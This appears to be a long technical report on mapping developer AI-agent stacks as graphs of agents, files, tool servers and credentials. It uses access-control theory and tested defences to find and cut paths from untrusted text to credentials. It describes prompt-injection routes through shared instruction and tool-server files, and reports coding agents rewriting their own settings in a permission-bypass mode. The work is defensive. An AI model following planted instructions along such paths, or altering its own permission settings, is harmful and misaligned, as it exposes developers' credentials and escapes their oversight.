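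The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization in February 2026, but only to request comments. An older NIST project, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), may be more immediately useful as a standard format for recording security controls and the evidence for them. Zheng and colleagues drew on it for their responsibility records, which they adapted to controls that several components share.

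An employer could keep similar records for its own stack. One entry might state that the editor agent must not change the terminal agent's settings file. It would list the person responsible, the file permission that enforces the rule, and the versions of both agents on which someone last tested it.

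## What must a model of the whole stack contain?

An employer can't write a rule against the editor agent changing the terminal agent's settings file until somebody notices that both agents use that file. To find such connections systematically, an assessor can draw the stack as a graph, with components as nodes and an arrow for each way one component can affect another.

### Nodes and edges

A model of a developer stack needs six kinds of node: agents, contexts, files, tool servers, credentials and outside services. A context is the text a language model works from in one session. Each context needs its own node when an agent runs several sessions or starts subagents, because a web page that enters one context doesn't automatically reach the others. If an agent has only one session, one node can represent both the agent and its context.

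Five kinds of edge connect them.

| Edge | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Content enters an agent's context while it works | Web page to editor agent |
| Write | An agent can change stored content | Editor agent to AGENTS.md |
| Load at start | An agent takes in a file automatically when a session begins | AGENTS.md to terminal agent |
| Call | An agent can use a tool server, credential or service | Terminal agent to cloud credential |
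| Delegate | An agent can hand work to another agent | Coding agent to operations agent |

Most of these are influence edges. An influence edge from A to B means that A's output can change what B does. When an agent reads a web page, the edge runs from the page to the agent, even though the agent opens the connection, because the page's text can change the agent's behavior.

A tool call usually needs a second edge, from the tool back to the agent, because the result enters the agent's context. The same is true of delegation. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) treats every direct link between agents as two-way, because the agent that takes on a task sends back text that may influence the agent that assigned it.

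The model must distinguish between sending a message, triggering an action and authorizing it. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) uses one graph for who can send messages to whom, another for who can trigger an action, and a separate list of whose signatures can authorize it. In its reimbursement example, an agent can forward a claim that someone approved a payment, but is not entitled to approve or make the payment. A graph with only one kind of edge would wrongly show that the agent can approve it. The agent lacks that power only because the payment tool checks signatures instead of accepting the message as proof.

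An agent's write edge to an instruction file is a normal part of these products. For example, *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) explains that an agent can create the first version of AGENTS.md.

According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), every tool process, subagent and MCP server that a coding agent starts inherits the agent's credentials, and other programs under the same user account can read them. In the model, an edge from an agent to a credential should therefore also cover the programs the agent starts. The assessor also has to check whether the other agents on the machine need the same edge.

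### Labels

Each edge needs labels for trust, protocol, approval and time. The trust label records who could have written the content, such as the developer, a colleague or a stranger. When an agent combines text from several people, its output should get the label of the least trusted author. The protocol label shows which checks could apply. A network call through MCP may carry a token with limited scopes, but a write to a local file carries no token.

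The approval label records whether somebody must agree before the step goes ahead. Product settings are a poor guide to this. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 configurations of three coding agents, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode. It listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a credentials file, and identified the smallest groups of participants that could bring about each one. The participants were the user, the agent and any reviewing model.

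Codex could achieve 597 of the 599 outcomes when it had to ask for approval and all of them with full access. The main difference was who had to take part. In the approval mode, 279 outcomes required both the agent and the user, but with full access the agent could achieve every outcome alone.

OpenCode's planning mode stops its main agent from using the ordinary file-editing tool. The agent can still run commands, so it could achieve the same 537 outcomes without the user as in building mode. Gemini CLI's planning mode also removed command access, which reduced the possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

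Chen and colleagues conclude that a control changes authority only if it removes routes to an outcome or makes the remaining routes require more participants. Blocking one route does not change authority if the same participants can reach the outcome by another. This also applies to a stack that combines several vendors' products, although the study examined each product separately.

An approval label also doesn't show how carefully the reviewer decides. Chen and colleagues count reviewers as participants whether or not they are diligent, and cite Anthropic's finding that people accept most permission prompts.

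The time label shows when an edge exists. For instance, a change to AGENTS.md reaches Codex only when Codex next starts. Some edges exist only in certain modes. *Ring-0 by Default* reports that all three agents it examined rewrote their own settings in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

A path through the graph is possible only if its steps can happen in order. If the steps take place at times *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ, then

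*t*₁ ≤ *t*₂ ≤ … ≤ *t*ₙ.

An agent may load a file days after another agent wrote it, so a graph of a single session would not show the connection.

### Effective authority

Let Grant(*a*) be everything that agent *a* has permission to do directly. Its effective authority, Eff(*a*), also includes the effective authority of every agent it can steer:

Eff(*a*) = Grant(*a*) ∪ ⋃ Eff(*b*),

where the large union covers every agent *b* that obeys something *a* can write. That may be a file, a message or a tool result.

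To calculate these sets, an assessor starts each agent's set with only its own grants, then adds the current sets of all the agents it can steer. The assessor repeats the second step until no set grows, which must happen eventually if the list of agents and permissions is fixed. Access-control theory addresses whether an answer is always possible when agents can create new agents and permissions.

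This method gives the least solution, meaning the smallest sets that satisfy the equations. Larger solutions can exist when two agents write files for each other, because each agent's set must then contain the other's. Adding "delete the customer database" to both sets would not violate the equations, even if no agent had that permission, but the least solution leaves it out.

The formula describes a worst case, in which *b* obeys whatever *a* writes and *a* can direct everything *b* can do. Real agents ignore or refuse many instructions. But *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that an instruction file has no built-in way to confirm that an agent followed it. Assessors therefore have no reliable figure for how often a planted instruction would work, and a single success could be enough to misuse a credential.

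Assuming the worst case, that the agent obeys every instruction it reads, is most useful when the graph contains no path from a stranger's text to a credential. If the graph is complete, even such an agent couldn't create a path. If there is a path, the assessor has something to investigate but hasn't yet shown that an attack would succeed.

Parisel defines a very similar quantity, effective autonomy, as all the actions assigned to an agent and to the agents it can reach through influence links. He also presents it as a conservative screening measure and doesn't claim that one agent commands another. The main difference is that Parisel's graph omits links whose potential impact is below a threshold the organization chooses. In the paper's fictional company, one agent reads a queue that another writes, but the graph omits this link because it scores about 0.014 against a threshold of about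 0.219. A company with hundreds of agents may need such a filter. In a small developer stack, keeping every link is safer because a minor one can complete a longer path.

Delegation can justify a less pessimistic formula. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that authority often passes down a chain of agents without any explicit narrowing, so an agent asked only to summarize documents might inherit permission to change them. If some software does narrow the authority, let *L*(*a*, *b*) be the set of actions that *a* can obtain through *b*. Then

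Eff(*a*) = Grant(*a*) ∪ ⋃ (Eff(*b*) ∩ *L*(*a*, *b*)).

For example, an operations agent may be able to read logs and restart the payment system, but let a particular coding agent request only log reading. *L* then contains only log reading, provided that a program outside the model rejects the coding agent's other requests. If the only protection is a written instruction to the operations agent, *L* has to include everything the operations agent can do.

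### The editor and terminal agents as a graph

The earlier example fits into six nodes. The editor agent E reads a web page W and can write two files in the repository. F is the instruction file. M declares tool servers, and takes the place of the settings file from the earlier version of the example. The terminal agent T loads both files and can use the cloud credential K. The edges are

W → E, E → F, E → M, F → T, M → T, T → K.

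The editor agent's reviewer would see the first three edges, which end at two project files. The terminal agent's reviewer would see the last three, which start at those files. No path leads from W to K in either set, but the full graph has two:

W → E → F → T → K

W → E → M → T → K.

The effective-authority formula gives the same result. Suppose that

Grant(E) = {read web pages, write F, write M}

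Grant(T) = {run commands, use K}.

The terminal agent follows instructions in files that the editor agent can write, so Eff(E) contains everything in Grant(T), including the use of K. The editor agent may also follow instructions on the web page. In the worst case, a stranger whose only permission is to edit that page therefore has the authority to use the credential.

The route through F works only if the editor agent writes a harmful instruction and the terminal agent's model follows it. The route through M is less demanding because a declaration there can cause the terminal agent's host to start a program without any decision by the model, although the host may ask the developer first. The approval label on M → T is therefore especially important.

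The example also assumes that the editor agent can't read K directly. If the credential is in a file that any program running under the developer's account can open, the graph needs another edge, E → K. The path W → E → K would then avoid both shared files, so protecting those files wouldn't be enough.

### Six ways to block the paths

A cut set is a set of edges whose removal blocks every path from a given source to a given sink. It is minimal if every edge in it is necessary. Both paths in the example use W → E and T → K, so removing either of these edges is enough. Otherwise, the assessor has to remove one of the two remaining edges on the path through F and one of the two on the path through M, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 more minimal cut sets, for a total of six.

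Suppose the developer adds a third agent, B, which reads public issues (I) and can write both files. This adds the edges I → B, B → F and B → M, which create two more paths to the credential.

| Minimal cut set | What it would take | Does it still work after B arrives? |
|---|---|---|
| {W → E} | The editor agent reads no untrusted web pages | No |
| {T → K} | The terminal agent and its programs can't use the credential | Yes |
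| {E → F, E → M} | The editor agent can't write either file | No |
| {E → F, M → T} | The editor agent can't write F, and the terminal agent loads only approved versions of M | No |
| {F → T, E → M} | The terminal agent loads only approved versions of F, and the editor agent can't write M | No |
| {F → T, M → T} | The terminal agent loads only approved versions of both files | Yes |

The larger graph has twelve minimal cut sets. All except {T → K} and {F → T, M → T} include at least one of B's edges, so nobody could have made those ten cuts before B was added.

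Checks at the point where the terminal agent loads files therefore still work when another agent gains write access, whereas a check on one writer doesn't cover the new agent. The difference in effort grows with the number of agents, because blocking write access for *n* agents that can write both files means removing 2*n* edges, while there are still only two loading edges. OpenAI's protection of the .codex/ folder against changes by Codex is a check on one writer, so it wouldn't stop Cursor from changing the same folder.

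Making a file read-only for every agent would also block any new agent that tries to write to it. But if the agents run under the account that owns the file, one of them may be able to change the permission back. Running the agents under a separate account or in a sandbox can prevent that.

"Approved versions" can mean that the terminal agent's host loads a file only if it matches a copy the developer has accepted. The team can still use the files, but somebody has to read each change before accepting it. If the developer accepts changes without reading them, the edge is still open in practice.

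Loading checks can become incomplete when the stack changes. If a product update makes the terminal agent load a third file that the editor agent can write, {F → T, M → T} no longer blocks every path. Claude Code's switch to reading AGENTS.md in some projects was such a change. Similarly, {T → K} would no longer block every path if another agent that loads the same files were given the credential.

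### An assessment procedure

These ideas lead to a procedure that a small team could follow:

1. List every agent, tool server, loaded file, credential and outside service, along with the version of each product.
2. Draw the edges and add their labels. Mark an uncertain edge as unknown instead of leaving it out.
3. Look for paths from each source of untrusted content to each operation that could do serious harm.
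4. Find the cut sets, choose one that the team can enforce, and test whether it works.
5. Update the graph and repeat the search after any change to products, files, permissions or approvals.

Configuration files are a good place to start the inventory, but their names can be misleading. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), the coding agent Aider often takes its guidance from CONVENTIONS.md, but many projects use a file with that name for human developers.

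Running programs provide a second source. Canale and Soulis describe an active agent as a tree of processes, with the host at the top and below it the MCP servers it has started and the shells and browsers they control. This tree can reveal a server that the inventory missed, but it omits servers that aren't running, which configuration files can reveal. To find servers set up for a single project, the assessor has to check each repository for files such as .mcp.json and .vscode/mcp.json.

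For step 3, an assessor can start at an untrusted source and follow the edges forward, or start at a credential and work backward to find everyone who could influence its use. A simple search is enough for a graph with a few dozen nodes, but larger graphs and probability estimates need more elaborate methods. Parisel suggests another useful query, which compares every influence link with a list of those the organization has deliberately allowed. In the example, the team may have intended the editor agent to update F but never considered whether it should write M.

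The smallest cut set isn't always the best. Removing W → E takes only one change, but an editor agent that can't read documentation on the web may be of little use. Removing T → K might require a person or a separate deployment system to release the software.

Matsuoka adds that some cuts are much easier to enforce than others. In Matsuoka's model, a dormant harmful instruction can reach many agents through a product release, through shared memory after release, or from another agent. Checking releases leaves the other two routes open, and filtering the messages that could activate the instruction leaves the route between agents open. An authorization check outside the AI model can block the harmful action whichever route the instruction took, and unlike a text filter, it doesn't have to recognize malicious wording.

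### When to reassess

Installing a single product can add edges to the graph for several agents. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a security tool for coding agents whose installer adds its MCP server to the settings of Claude Code, Codex and Google's Antigravity. The product also approves some of its own tools in advance in Claude Code and Antigravity, and delivers summaries of unread messages to Codex along with tool results. It aims to run more of the agents' work inside a sandbox, which may well make the stack safer. But the three agents now share a server and Codex has a new source of text, so a graph made before the installation would be out of date.

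Software can detect many such changes. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose a standard record of what an agent may do, with fields for its tools, credentials, memory, approvals and delegation. They made records for 13 open-source agents, then introduced 33 changes, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or turning off logging. A program that compared the old and new records found all 33 changes and correctly identified the type of each.

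The result is limited because the record had a field for everything that changed. The program compares declarations, so it can't detect a permission that nobody declared. Still, many reassessments could start with this kind of automatic comparison. A team would then need to redraw only the affected part of the graph, but it should search the whole graph again because one new edge can connect previously separate parts.

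### What the graph leaves out

The graph doesn't record what messages say, so a note about indentation and a planted instruction to deploy software would both follow the same edge from the editor agent to AGENTS.md. An assessor can see that the path exists but has to look at the files or test the agents to learn whether anyone has used it.

The graph also does not capture human judgment. The approval label is the same whether a developer reads a new tool-server declaration closely and rejects it or approves it to get back to work.

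Unknown edges are the most serious omission. The formula assumes complete obedience, so it tends to overstate what an agent can bring about through the edges it contains, but a missing edge can make it understate what the agent can do. These errors don't cancel out, so a finding that no path exists is only as reliable as the inventory of edges. Chen and colleagues' measurements have the same problem, because any route they overlooked could only increase what a configuration can do.

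The formula also lists abilities separately, but some abilities combine to create new ones. In Spera's example, someone who can write any file and run a file can run any code. To include such effects, an assessor has to add the new ability to Eff(*a*) whenever both of the original abilities are present, then repeat the calculation.

Even evidence for every edge doesn't prove that the whole path works. Matsuoka warns that experiments on separate steps can show that each is feasible, but not that anyone has completed the full sequence or that each step would be as likely to succeed within it. In the example, one test might show that the editor agent sometimes copies text from a web page into F, and another that the terminal agent usually follows F. The copied text might still be too garbled for the terminal agent to act on.

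### How existing inventories compare

Software companies keep bills of materials, which list the packages in a product. Several groups have proposed versions for agents. The one closest to an ordinary parts list appears in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), as a concept without a working tool. Its sample entry for a file server includes a version number and permission to read one folder and write to another. The entry doesn't show which other programs read the second folder, so a model built only from such entries would include the server but not its connections to those programs.

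*MCP Pitfall Lab* proposes a bill of materials that also covers what a server's tools mean to an agent, including their descriptions, high-risk parameters and whether each tool acts as a source or a sink. These details would be useful as labels. Dutta and Moharir's records go further, with fields for shared memory and delegation, but each record covers only one agent, so somebody would still have to compare records to discover that two agents use the same file.

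*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to a stack graph with its Agent-BOM. The graph has one layer for lasting components such as models, tools and memory, and another for what happens during a task, including the agent's goals, decisions and actions. Edges record reading, writing, tool use, delegation and shared memory. An auditor investigating a suspicious event traces it back to its origin and forward to its effects, then checks the trust and permission labels along that path.

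Li and colleagues built these graphs from live runs of the OpenClaw agent environment and reconstructed four complex attacks. The method suits investigation after an incident because the second layer consists of events that took place, but a stack assessment has to include paths that nobody has used yet. Agent-BOM also relies on complete and accurate activity records, which several competing products might not provide in a compatible form.

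Program analysis can find possible connections before anyone uses them. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts agents, tools, memory and approval rules from source code, along with the links between them. The system detects when one agent writes to a shared store that another reads, the same pattern as E → F → T.

In a comparison on 100 projects, AGENTFLOW recorded 2,295 components and 1,008 links between agents and other components. Trusera's inventory tool recorded 3,615 entries but no links. Many of its entries were software packages, which matter for other kinds of security review.

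AGENTFLOW also reported possible routes from prompts to dangerous tools in 238 of 5,399 programs. Wang and colleagues checked 100 of its reports by hand and confirmed 73. In 25 of the other 27, the route was real but the operation at the end was less harmful than its label indicated, such as reading from a database instead of changing it. Labeling these operations accurately would therefore have removed most of the false alarms. AGENTFLOW can't yet map an ordinary developer stack, because it analyzes programs built with five agent frameworks and excludes finished products such as Claude Code.

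### How formal MCP models compare

Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, model a system as a set of agents, servers, tools, resources and connections, with a security label for each tool and resource. One of their four safety properties limits what an agent can do at any moment. If σ is the current state of the system, then for every agent *a*

eff(σ, *a*) ⊆ cap(*a*) ∩ ⋃ perm(*t*),

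where cap(*a*) is what the agent has been granted and the union covers the declared permissions of the tools it is using. An agent must therefore stay within both its own grants and the permissions of its tools.

Both agents in the worked example can satisfy this rule. The editor agent has permission to write project files, and the terminal agent has permission to use its credential. The rule checks each agent only against its own limits, so it doesn't detect that a web page can, through the two files, influence how the terminal agent uses the credential.

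Two of the other properties restrict how information moves between servers and could catch some combinations. However, the model's only actions are MCP operations, such as calling a tool or reading a resource. A mixed-stack version would also need to include an agent's built-in command for writing a file and the automatic loading of AGENTS.md at the start of a session.

Acharya and Gupta haven't implemented their framework, and they list proving that secure tools remain secure when combined as an open problem. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes formal verification of MCP systems as largely open. The paper suggests verifying the limits around a language model, since nobody can verify the model itself as they would ordinary code. In the worked example, those limits would be the checks on F → T, M → T and T → K.

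## What can access-control theory say about the reach of a stack?

The effective-authority calculation always finishes if the list of agents and permissions is fixed. In a working stack the list can keep growing, because coding agents create files, start subagents and register tool servers. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no general method can determine who might end up with a given right when the list can grow.

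### The access matrix and the safety question

Their model is a table called an access matrix. It has a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each thing a subject might use. Each cell lists the rights that the subject holds. For the editor agent E and the terminal agent T from the earlier example, it looks like this:

| | Instruction file F | Tool-server file M | Cloud credential K |
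|---|---|---|---|
| Editor agent E | write | write | none |
| Terminal agent T | read | read | use |

Commands change the table. A command first checks that certain rights are present, then performs one or more of six basic operations: adding or deleting a right, and creating or destroying a subject or an object. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give another program the right to read that file.

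A command "leaks" a right if it adds the right to a cell that didn't contain it. A starting table is unsafe for that right if some sequence of commands can leak it. Ordinary file sharing is a leak in this sense, so Harrison and colleagues advise removing trusted subjects from the table before the test. In a developer stack, an assessor would remove the developer, who could give any agent any right, but keep the agents, because a stranger's text might steer them.

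### Why no general method exists

The proof shows that commands of this kind can simulate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each cell of the tape is represented by a subject, and a right that the subject holds over itself represents the symbol in that cell. An "own" right links each cell to the next, and another right marks the machine's position and current state. The commands carry out the machine's moves and create a new subject whenever the machine needs more tape.

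The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. A method that could always predict whether a right would leak could therefore also predict whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which mathematicians had long known to be impossible.

The result covers arbitrary rules, so an assessor may still be able to answer the question for a particular system. Under some restrictions on the rules, the question can always be answered.

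| Rules | Can a program always decide? |
|---|---|
| No restriction | No |
| Commands never delete or destroy anything | No |
| Each command performs one basic operation | Yes |
| Commands never create anything | Yes, but the time needed probably grows exponentially |
| The take-grant rules described below | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the graph |

The second row comes from later work by Harrison and Ruzzo, which Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* summarizes. For the third row, Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* corrects an error in a proof about how hard the decision is. Harrison and colleagues considered single-operation systems too limited to be realistic.

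### Do coding agents fall under the hard case?

When a host starts a subagent and gives it tools, it creates a subject and adds several rights in one step, which the single-operation rule forbids. Creation alone doesn't make it impossible to determine what a stack can reach, since the take-grant rules allow unlimited creation and the question can still be answered under them. It can become unanswerable when creation is combined with commands that check several rights and make several changes, and a host's rules could well be that elaborate.

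An assessor can often avoid the problem by representing a subagent and the agent that started it as one node. This works if the subagent never gets more permissions than its creator, because the creator could then do or pass on anything the subagent could. The graph stays the same size however many subagents start. The method errs on the side of caution and causes some false alarms, because the assessor has to assume that the creator has read everything the subagent has read.

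This simplification fails if creating something adds authority. An agent that can write a tool-server declaration may cause the host to start a server with a credential the agent doesn't have. Such a server needs its own node, even if it doesn't exist yet.

Some product rules also don't fit the access matrix, whose commands can check that a right is present but not that one is absent. For instance, deleting a project's CLAUDE.md can make Claude Code start reading AGENTS.md. A cautious model assumes that Claude Code may load either file.

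*SoK* (2025), a survey of agent authorization, makes a broader claim about undecidability. It points out that an agent with memory and repeated tool use can imitate a Turing machine, so no method can always predict whether the agent will take a particular action, and it concludes that nobody can quantify the risk beforehand. But the safety question doesn't require such a prediction, because it concerns only whether a permitted sequence of steps exists. An assessor can assume that the agent might take any permitted step.

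More importantly, a safe answer may not mean much. If no command in the table above can give E the right to use K, the table is safe in that respect. But a web page can still influence how T uses K, because this attack doesn't need to transfer any right.

### Take-grant and the movement of rights

Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) warned in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* that simple protection rules can interact in extremely complex ways. Their take-grant model fixes the rules in advance, which makes the safety question easy to answer. Bishop (1988) presents the model in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* as a graph in which each arrow runs from the holder of a right to its target. The arrow for reading a web page therefore points from the agent to the page, the reverse of an influence edge.

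There are four rules:

1. Take: if *x* has the "take" right over *y*, *x* can copy any right that *y* holds.
2. Grant: if *x* has the "grant" right over *y*, *x* can give *y* any right that *x* holds.
3. Create: a subject can create a new node and hold any rights over it.
4. Remove: a subject can give up its rights over a node.

To find out whether *x* could ever get a right over *y*, an assessor looks for a node *s* that already has that right and for a suitable chain of take and grant arrows between *x* and *s*. Subjects joined directly by such arrows form an "island", within which each can obtain any right the others hold. Bridges, which are certain paths through passive objects, connect the islands.

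If two subjects cooperate, the direction of the arrow between them does not matter. Suppose A can take rights from B, and B wants a right that A holds. B creates a new object with take and grant rights over it. A takes the grant right from B and uses it to give the object the right B wants. B then takes that right from the object. A reviewer who assumed that rights could flow only from B to A would miss this transfer.

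### When information moves but rights don't

A file's contents can reach someone who never gets the right to read it, for example if a colleague with access makes them a copy. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, call this de facto transfer, as opposed to the de jure transfer of the right itself. They added four rules for de facto transfer to the model.

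| Rule | If | Then | Example in a stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | *x* can read an object that *z* can write | *x* can learn what *z* knows | T loads an instruction file that E writes |
| Pass | *y* can read *z* and write to *x* | *z*'s content can reach *x* | E copies text from a web page into F |
| Spy | *x* can read *y*, and *y* can read *z* | *x* can learn what *z* contains | An agent reads the output of a subagent that has read a bug report |
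| Find | *z* can write to *y*, and *y* can write to *x* | *z*'s content can reach *x* | A coding agent messages an operations agent, which writes to a log |

In the example, the post rule connects T to E through the file F. The spy rule then connects T to the web page that E reads, so the page's text can reach the terminal agent. But the graph has no take or grant arrows, so E can never obtain K. Bishop shows that a program can answer both questions in time proportional to the size of the graph.

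These rules fit much of a developer stack. Handing another agent a credential is a grant, and starting a subagent with inherited permissions is a creation followed by a grant. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes a similar division, with one graph of who delegated authority and another of where content came from. The proposed design checks both graphs at each tool call.

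The division breaks down for credentials. In a system built for take-grant, ordinary programs can't read or forge the data that represents a right. But a developer's token is plain text that works for anyone who has it, so reading the token file amounts to taking the right. An assessor should therefore treat any route by which the token's text can leave the file as a possible transfer of authority.

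The model also has no scopes, expiry dates or approval prompts, and its theorems assume that every subject cooperates. That assumption is less extreme for agents than it sounds, since planted text can make an agent cooperate without its user's knowledge. But the de facto rules cover only the text's arrival, not the next step, in which T follows the text and uses K. The effective-authority formula adds that step by assuming that T obeys.

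In his doctoral thesis, *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, Bishop concluded that an extended version of the take-grant model could find security flaws in existing systems. In related work, *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) covers networks whose computers have each passed a separate security review. It gives an algorithm for finding routes that let an attacker pass data improperly between these computers without defeating any computer rated safe for that flow. For agents, *Overlaying Governance* (2026) uses formal graph rules to add delegations to an existing authorization graph, and proves that the additions preserve the properties it specifies.

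### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a well-known precedent for the missing step, in a nearly true story about a compiler at the computer time-sharing company Tymshare. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a system folder, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it.

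The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. It had authority from both the user and the company, and had no way to specify which to use when it opened a file.

Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could reject file names in the system folder, but some users might legitimately write there. It could reject the billing file by name, but the folder held other sensitive files, and someone would have to keep a list of them up to date. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between two sources of authority, then found that some programs needed more than two.

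Hardy's solution is a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a thing and gives its holder the right to use it. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file. A user who wanted debugging output would supply a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it, so the compiler wouldn't need to check anything.

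### Several parties in one context

The terminal agent is in much the same position as the compiler because it has the developer's credential and reads a file that another party may have written. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) describes an agent with a user's credential as a deputy whose judgment is itself generated.

Capabilities help less here because a language model produces each tool call from its whole context, which may include a stranger's bug report. The compiler's code, by contrast, always used one capability for statistics and another for debugging output, whatever text the user supplied. The bug report comes with no capability, but the model can still use the developer's capability to follow instructions in the report. Checking that capability confirms that the agent may perform the action but doesn't identify whose request led to it.

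A host could give each party's text a separate context with only that party's rights. This works for unrelated jobs, but some tasks require mixing text from different parties. For example, a developer who asks an agent to fix a reported bug wants the report to influence the code.

Capabilities still limit the damage. If the developer gives an agent a capability that only lets it read logs for the next hour, planted text can't make the agent use it to restart the payment system. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes capabilities of this kind, with limits on use, optional expiry dates and a record of who passed them on. An agent can pass on only the same rights or narrower ones, a restriction known as attenuation.

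*Agent-ZTA* (2026) revives Hardy's separation of authorities in another form. Each request must identify the chain of delegation that supports it, and a policy outside the agent determines which chains are valid for that request. An agent that works for two people therefore can't quietly combine their permissions. The check doesn't reveal whether someone outside both chains wrote the text that prompted the request.

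### Checking each call outside the model

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined what happens after a model has been misled. The paper's "capability gates" are lists of tools that a model may use, not capabilities in Hardy's sense. Such a list can let an agent issue refunds, but it doesn't limit their size or determine who receives them.

Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three sets of tools for building agents: LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools or actions are available, but by default none of them checks the values in a call against a policy and blocks calls that violate it. Developers can add such a check themselves, so Mellafe Zuvic treats this as a weak default rather than a vulnerability.

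The proposed remedy, ScopeGate, is ordinary code between the model and its tools. For each call it checks that:

1. the policy lists the tool;
2. restricted values, such as the receiving account, are on an approved list;
3. any payment is a valid number within a limit;
4. calls that need one have an identifier that prevents accidental repetition.

ScopeGate blocks everything else, including calls that cause an error during the checks. In a demonstration with a simulated payment service, LangChain transferred money to an attacker's account, while ScopeGate blocked the identical call. It also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it. Those tests had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which accepted a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number".

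In another test, an AI attacker made 40 attempts and received ScopeGate's reasons for each refusal. Twenty-nine of the attempts were unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate blocked them all. Of the rest, nine were malformed and two were harmless. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten calls are too few to show how often it would interrupt real work.

The policy must never come from a model, even indirectly. In a mixed stack, then, no agent should be able to write the file containing the approved list. The method also suits payments better than general coding, because a company can list its valid bank accounts but a developer can't list every safe command or code change.

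### Budgets that only shrink

ChainCaps, which Jiang and colleagues designed to stop permission laundering, attaches the limits to data. Each piece of data has a budget, the set of places it may still go or actions it may still feed. If a tool *t* produces *y* from inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ, the new budget is

*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ),

where Pass(*t*) is the most that the tool's policy file, or manifest, allows its output to do. Suppose the agent may only display salary data but may display or send public news. A summary of both has the budget

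{display} ∩ {display, send} = {display},

so ChainCaps blocks an attempt to email it. No number of further steps can restore permission to send, unless someone issues a signed, single-use exception.

ChainCaps can't determine which words in the model's context led to a call, so it keeps one budget for the whole context, and anything the model reads can only reduce it. This addresses the mixing problem directly but bluntly. If web pages have a budget that excludes deploying software, an agent that has read a web page can't deploy anything until its context budget is reset. In a set of difficult harmless scenarios, resetting the budget between tasks reduced wrongly blocked work from 45 to 20 percent.

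Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones, with five models and three runs of each. Attacks succeeded in 25 to 68 percent of runs without ChainCaps, depending on the model, and in at most 4.8 percent with it. Agents using ChainCaps still completed at least 96 percent of the harmless tasks. The tasks deliberately concentrated on dangerous combinations, so the attack rates without ChainCaps don't describe ordinary use. The remaining failures included data sent through shell commands and scripts that ran later, both common in software development.

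### One bad manifest is enough

The quality of the manifests mattered most. In a separate test, manifests written by experts blocked every attack, and those written with a checklist blocked 90.9 percent. Naive manifests blocked 27.3 percent of attacks and also blocked half of the legitimate work.

Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, argues that even a high blocking rate can be misleading. If *M* people independently write the rules for *M* confidential data sources, and each makes a dangerous mistake with probability *p*, the chance of at least one open route is

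1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*.

With an 8 percent error rate, the rules block 92 percent of attacks however many tools there are. But the chance that at least one route is open is about 22 percent with three confidential sources and more than 99 percent with 60.

Karunanithi also had 15 AI models write manifests for 114 real tools from four MCP servers. The manifests blocked 89 percent of attacks on average, but nine of the 15 models' sets left at least one route open. The mistakes clustered in some models, while others made few or none. If the mistakes had been independent, nearly all the sets would have had an open route. When the models also received a written policy, six sets had an open route. With the policy, the three strongest models made one such mistake in 279 decisions, which opened a route in one set.

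A stack with tools from many vendors is probably closer to the independent case, because each vendor writes its own manifest. Having one competent team write or check all the manifests should reduce the risk, although a misunderstanding on that team could affect many tools.

### Does every vendor have to take part?

Attenuation seems to require cooperation from every product in a chain. If the editor agent receives a narrow right but the next agent uses the developer's full credential, the limit no longer applies. Otsuka and colleagues found that identity products for agents use incompatible credential formats and delegation rules. In Wei and Xiong's example of how limits get lost between systems, permission to send one summary to Alice becomes a credential for sending mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid.

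One approach is to put the limits in the credential. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that cryptographic attenuation prevents later agents from expanding the permissions they receive. The agents in between then don't have to be trustworthy, but the service that finally receives the credential has to understand and enforce the limits. Limits on individual credentials also don't limit what the agents can do in total. As Wei and Xiong point out, two agents that may each make one purchase can make two between them, so a shared budget needs a common record that both must check.

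Another approach is to keep the credential away from the agents. The same survey describes a custodian that holds credentials, checks each request against what the user has granted and performs the operation itself. ChainCaps similarly works as a proxy between agents and MCP servers, without changes to either. These designs don't need every vendor to adopt a new standard, but they work only if every route to the protected operation passes through the custodian or proxy.

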